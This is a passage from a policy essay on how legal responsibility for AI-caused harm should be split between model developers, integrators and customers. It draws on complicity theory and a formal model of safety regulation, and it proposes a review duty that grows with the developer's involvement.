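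| Surveillance tool on downloaded weights | None outside armed conflict | Unlikely if the model is sound | Very unlikely, since the developer knew nothing of the tool | Unclear, since a stranger's download is hardly a business relationship |

The targeting platform could kill the most people, but the model's developer has almost no binding duties there because weapons law leaves the review to the customer. The consumer app creates the greatest legal risk for the model's developer, mainly because the developer's engineers helped design it.

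Component liability and aiding and abetting can also give opposite answers about the same engineers. If they redesign a chatbot's manner without noticing the danger, their employer may be liable for the design but has not knowingly helped anyone do wrong. If they notice the danger but give only routine technical advice, the employer's main risk is liability for aiding and abetting rather than for the design.

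In the malicious software case, American civil law may treat ordinary service that continues after a warning as too passive to count as help, while under the OECD's guidance, continuing can turn a direct link to the harm into a contribution. The OECD's position is more sensible here, because the developer loses almost nothing by closing one criminal's account, and doing so harms no honest customer.

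Under most of the tests, the developer of the downloaded weights has few obligations, which leaves the people under surveillance with a claim only against the tool's makers and users. In the real case, OpenAI was the company best able to act because it could close the makers' ChatGPT accounts, even though its own model did not run the tool. A duty that covered only the component's supplier would not have applied to OpenAI.

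### Degrees of complicity

Lepora and Goodin's philosophical book on complicity helps to compare these cases because it treats involvement in a wrong as a matter of degree. The book grew out of a soldier's question to Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, about whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. Her answer may have protected his victims from disease, but she wondered whether it also made her complicit.

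A short summary of the book *On complicity and compromise* (2017) separates accomplices from people who carry out a wrong together, who each bear full responsibility for it. It also excludes people whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past. For people between these two groups, complicity varies with how close their contribution was to the wrong, how often they made it and whether it could be reversed.

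A developer that hosts a model processing 20,000 benefit files a month contributes closely and frequently to any wrong the system does, but it can stop. Publishing weights is a single act, further from any particular wrong, and nobody can undo it. The account therefore gives no simple ranking of hosted and open models, but it suggests that a host should be careful throughout the contract and a publisher before release.

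*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) ties an accomplice's blame to how bad the wrong is, not to how much the person who commits it is to blame. If Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots someone, Jim does the worse act, but Sam is more to blame. An official with less than three minutes per file may likewise have a good excuse for approving a wrongful suspension. That excuse does not reduce the suppliers' blame, because the claimant has still lost her rent money.

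They also define what a contributor should have known as whatever it could have found out that was worth the time and effort. A developer could have asked the Pentagon how long officers spend on each target, but it could not have asked an unknown person who downloaded a file.

A review of the book, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, highlights its low threshold for requiring people to justify their choices. People who may be contributing to a wrong have "a case to answer", but their justification may succeed. Oskar Schindler, for example, contributed to the Nazi war effort and saved Jewish workers by doing so. This threshold suits a duty to review much better than it suits liability. A developer that supplies a benefits agency should have to explain why it went ahead, and often it will have a good explanation.

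The reviewer finds the framework "a bit clunky" and expects some readers to consider it too permissive. Someone who believes no company should help any army choose targets will not accept that a good enough purpose can justify doing so.

### Ways to divide responsibility

One group of proposals makes each organisation responsible for the layer it controls. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* distinguishes five layers: choosing what the model optimises, training it, deploying it, prompting it, and watching for harm afterwards. A developer is responsible for the model's general tendencies and known failures, and an integrator for the application and its safeguards. If an integrator removes the safeguards, some of the developer's responsibility shifts to the integrator. The article compares a model to a die, whose maker chooses the number of sides and how to weight them, but not which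 number comes up.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI system to an identified legal person, which would at least help a victim find someone to sue. But harm often arises from how layers interact, as it did in the benefits case. Reed and colleagues point out that individually reasonable choices can combine into a failure for which nobody is fully responsible. An organisation that checks only its own layer will not find such a failure.

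Economists often prefer to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* applies this to finance, where a brokerage that uses a generic model already has a compliance team and knows the rules better than the developer does. That is convincing for securities law, but who can prevent harm most cheaply depends on the precaution. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, it is more reliable to stop a model from producing prohibited content than to have every integrator build its own filter. As a rule of thumb, *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) suggests that controls on the developer work best for harms anyone can recognise without context, such as child sexual abuse material, while controls on integrators are more precise but require someone to monitor particular uses.

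Choosing a single cheapest preventer also creates a problem when several organisations could each reduce the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party left without exposure will invest too little in prevention. It notes that the person who approves the last step may be exposed while the designer of the part that caused the error is not. This puts the hurried benefits official in what *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) calls a "moral crumple zone", where blame falls on the nearest human operator despite that person's limited control.

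Assigning responsibility by whether a developer tailored its model to a use is easy, but like the design test in export law, it misses a standard model built into a targeting platform. It can also penalize the more careful developer: if tailoring alone created liability, a developer that trained a version to warn officers about outdated records would face more risk than one that shipped its ordinary model without asking how it would be used. Tailoring is therefore a better reason to require a thorough review than to impose liability.

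Other proposals pool the cost of harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites the American tax on vaccine doses, which pays for vaccine injuries, and the common insurance fund for nuclear operators. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards are settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a federal scheme for physical injuries modelled on workers' compensation. It would pay fixed benefits and bar state lawsuits over the injuries it covers.

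A pool could pay an injured person within months, without a dispute over which company's part of the system failed. But if every developer pays the same levy, none saves money by being careful, so developers with worse records would have to pay more. Logue's scheme also would not help the benefits claimant, whose loss was financial. Pooling is most useful for paying people who cannot prove their case, and it cannot replace a duty to look for problems beforehand.

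### What happens when only integrators have to be safe

Regulating only integrators can make products less safe, though lawmakers may favor it because integrators know most about how people will use their products. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how safety can fall, using a formal model in which a developer and then an integrator build a product.

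1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the integrator or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the technology to safety level β₀.
4. The integrator raises it to β₁ and sells the product.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Revenue grows in proportion to the product's safety, and each firm's cost grows with the square of its own safety work. If δ is the developer's share of revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two firms' costs, then

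developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

integrator's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The table sets r, c₀ and c₁ to 1 and splits the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's work | Integrator's work | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Integrator: 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
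| Integrator: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Integrator: 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.372 | 0 |
| Developer: 0.50; integrator: 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the integrator adds 0.25 to the product's safety, however safe the model it receives. If the developer does less, the product is less safe and earns less, so the developer has a reason to contribute. If the integrator must meet a minimum of 0.40, the developer can do nothing, because the integrator has to make up the difference to sell the product. The integrator then does more work, the developer earns more, and the product is 20% less safe than it would be with no rule.

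Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms receive part of the revenue, some minimum below the unregulated level has this effect. The developer does not always stop work completely. When the firms could bargain over the split in the 0.49 example, the developer did nearly as much work as before but took about 88% of the revenue, which left the integrator with no profit.

A strict rule for the integrator does raise safety, as the 0.80 row shows, although the developer still does less than it would with no rule. Minimum levels for both firms work best. In the last row, the product is twice as safe and both firms earn more than without regulation. The minimum levels let each firm trust the other to do its share, which an agreement alone would not. Under an agreement, once the developer had done its 0.50, the integrator could add only 0.25, raising its own profit to 0.313 and leaving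 the developer with 0.125.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The main proof treats safety as a single number, so the integrator can make up for any work the developer skips. In practice, an integrator can demand page references but cannot retrain a model that loses letters, so a developer that cut back might leave a fault nobody else could repair. The model also assumes that safer products earn more. A hospital may well pay more for accurate medication lists, but people whose benefits are suspended by an agency are not customers of the firm that supplies the agency's software. If nobody pays for their safety, the developer may already have been doing little to protect them, and a rule for integrators would then have little effect on the developer's work.

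Laufer acknowledges in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. For example, it cannot show whether the EU's coming rules for high-risk systems are weak in this sense, because nobody has measured how much safety work the firms would do without them. But it does give lawmakers a good reason to require something from developers as well.

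### A review duty that grows with involvement

For most customers, the developer would ask only what the system is for. It would review the use more closely if the system affects someone's income, health or freedom, if it helps people use force, or if the customer wants a version of the model adapted to its work. The closer review would cover how people act on the output and how they correct mistakes.

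This amount of review is practical. Suppose 2,000 of a developer's 100,000 customers need a closer review that takes one working day, and another 100 with adapted models need ten days each. That is 3,000 working days, or a year's work for about 14 full-time reviewers. Giving every customer a one-day review would take about 450. In the benefits case, the developer could have made the contract conditional on payments continuing during appeals.

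Once the system is running, the developer would review the use again when something important changes, such as a new model version or far more requests than the customer had described. It could also ask each year how many planted mistakes the customer's staff had caught.

A developer that received a specific warning would have the strictest duties. It would have to reply, question the integrator within days, and record what it decided and why. It would start with the narrowest measure likely to work, but if people were losing their homes, it would have to act before the investigation was complete.

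After a harm occurred, the developer would keep the relevant records, test whether the fault could recur and tell other customers who might have the same problem. A court or a compensation fund would decide whether the developer should pay. Reviewing a use would not make the developer responsible for everything the customer did.

The same duty would require very different things in the four cases.

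| Case | Before supply | During use | After a specific warning | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting platform | Ask whether the state's own review covers this use and how officers check targets | Test each new version and request the results of planted mistakes | Demand an answer; refuse new work or renewal without one | Give investigators the test results |
| Consumer app | Have people who did not build the app review its design | Track complaints and injuries | Correct or withdraw the developer's part | Disclose the design records |
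| Malicious software | Check the customer's identity | Run automated misuse checks | Close the account at once | Share evidence with victims and investigators |
| Downloaded weights | Test for severe misuse before release | No duty to trace downloads | Deny the tool's makers other services and alert companies that host the model for them | Use the findings in the next release |

The duty to review uses at the signing stage is least effective against malicious software, because a spy will not disclose the plan on a form. Automated checks and fast responses matter more against such software.

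Regulators could introduce much of this through customers they already supervise. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource important work to make sure their suppliers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms for financial firms. A benefits ministry could similarly refuse to buy any system whose model developer had not completed a review. Developers would find it much harder to ignore a rule covering every public agency in a country than a demand from a single software firm.

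Britain can also supervise some suppliers directly. Since 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. These companies must file annual self-assessments and run tests and incident exercises. The scheme is meant to prevent disruption rather than unfair treatment, but it shows that a state can impose duties on a supplier several steps away from the public. Reed and colleagues warn that developers could face overlapping and contradictory rules if every country did this, and that foreign governments may object. A common questionnaire accepted by several countries would reduce the overlap and contradictions.

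### Objections to the duty

Critics such as Joel Thayer would object that companies should not police governments. An elected government answers to voters, unlike a developer's executives. Under this review, the state still decides what is lawful. The developer asks its questions before signing and can decline the contract, but the duty gives it no right to switch off a model during an operation. A statute that set the questions for every supplier would also help. The Pentagon counted an Anthropic executive's inquiry as evidence of a security risk, which would be harder to do if all its suppliers had to make the same inquiry. But a government that does not want to answer can exempt itself from the statute. For armed forces, the duty would probably work better as a procurement rule that binds the buyer, though it would achieve little against a determined government.

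Customers may fear that a duty to review would require developers to spy on them. Lawyers, journalists and hospitals have good reasons to keep their work from an AI company. The review should therefore cover how the system works, not what the prompts contain, and most customers should have to answer only one question. A customer could lie, but a false written answer would give the developer clear grounds to end the contract and give investigators evidence of intent.

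A harder problem is that customers who dislike questions can go to a supplier who asks none. Nvidia and Palantir have already shown that large firms will switch models over a dispute about stored data. But the duty can reduce harm even if many customers leave. Suppose an unreviewed system makes ten serious mistakes a year, and a review cuts this to five. Suppose also that customers who leave choose a worse model and make 15. If L is the share who leave, the average is

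5(1 − L) + 15L = 5 + 10L

This stays below ten as long as fewer than half of the customers leave. The figures are invented, and customers with something to hide would probably leave at a higher rate. If everyone who sells in a market had to do the review, and public bodies had to do it when they buy, customers would have fewer suppliers to switch to. A capable customer could still run downloaded model weights.

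Developers who release a model openly cannot review the uses of people they will never meet, so a duty to trace every download would in effect ban open-weight models. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that such models may prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but that they also make it harder to restrain malicious users and enforce rules. For the published file, the developer's duty should therefore end at release, except for passing on warnings. It should continue for anything the developer does afterwards, such as hosting the model or adapting it for a customer. A company that hosts someone else's open model for paying customers would take over the duty to ask those customers about their uses. This still leaves a gap in protection for people watched by a tool like the one built on Llama. Testing before release can reduce the danger somewhat, but surveillance of this kind needs only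 ordinary abilities to read and sort text, and no developer could remove those without ruining the model.

The last objection is that more duties could make developers more afraid to learn about risks. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence law as the main basis for developers' liability, but argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and disclosing risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must have the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating properly. A review duty follows the same reasoning, because a developer that fails to ask about a use breaches the duty even if no harm results.

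Developers that review uses honestly also need some protection. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* recommends safe harbours, rules that shield organisations from liability if they followed a careful process. A developer that asked sensible questions and acted on the answers could then be protected from claims that it should have discovered what the customer hid. It would lose that protection if it learned of a danger and did nothing.

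Under such a safe harbour, developers could easily end up collecting forms that nobody reads. A regulator could guard against this by sending developers a few invented applications each year. One might describe a benefits agency that plans to stop payments before appeals and to give officials two and a half minutes per file. If a developer approved it without asking any questions, the regulator would know that the developer's reviews were inadequate.
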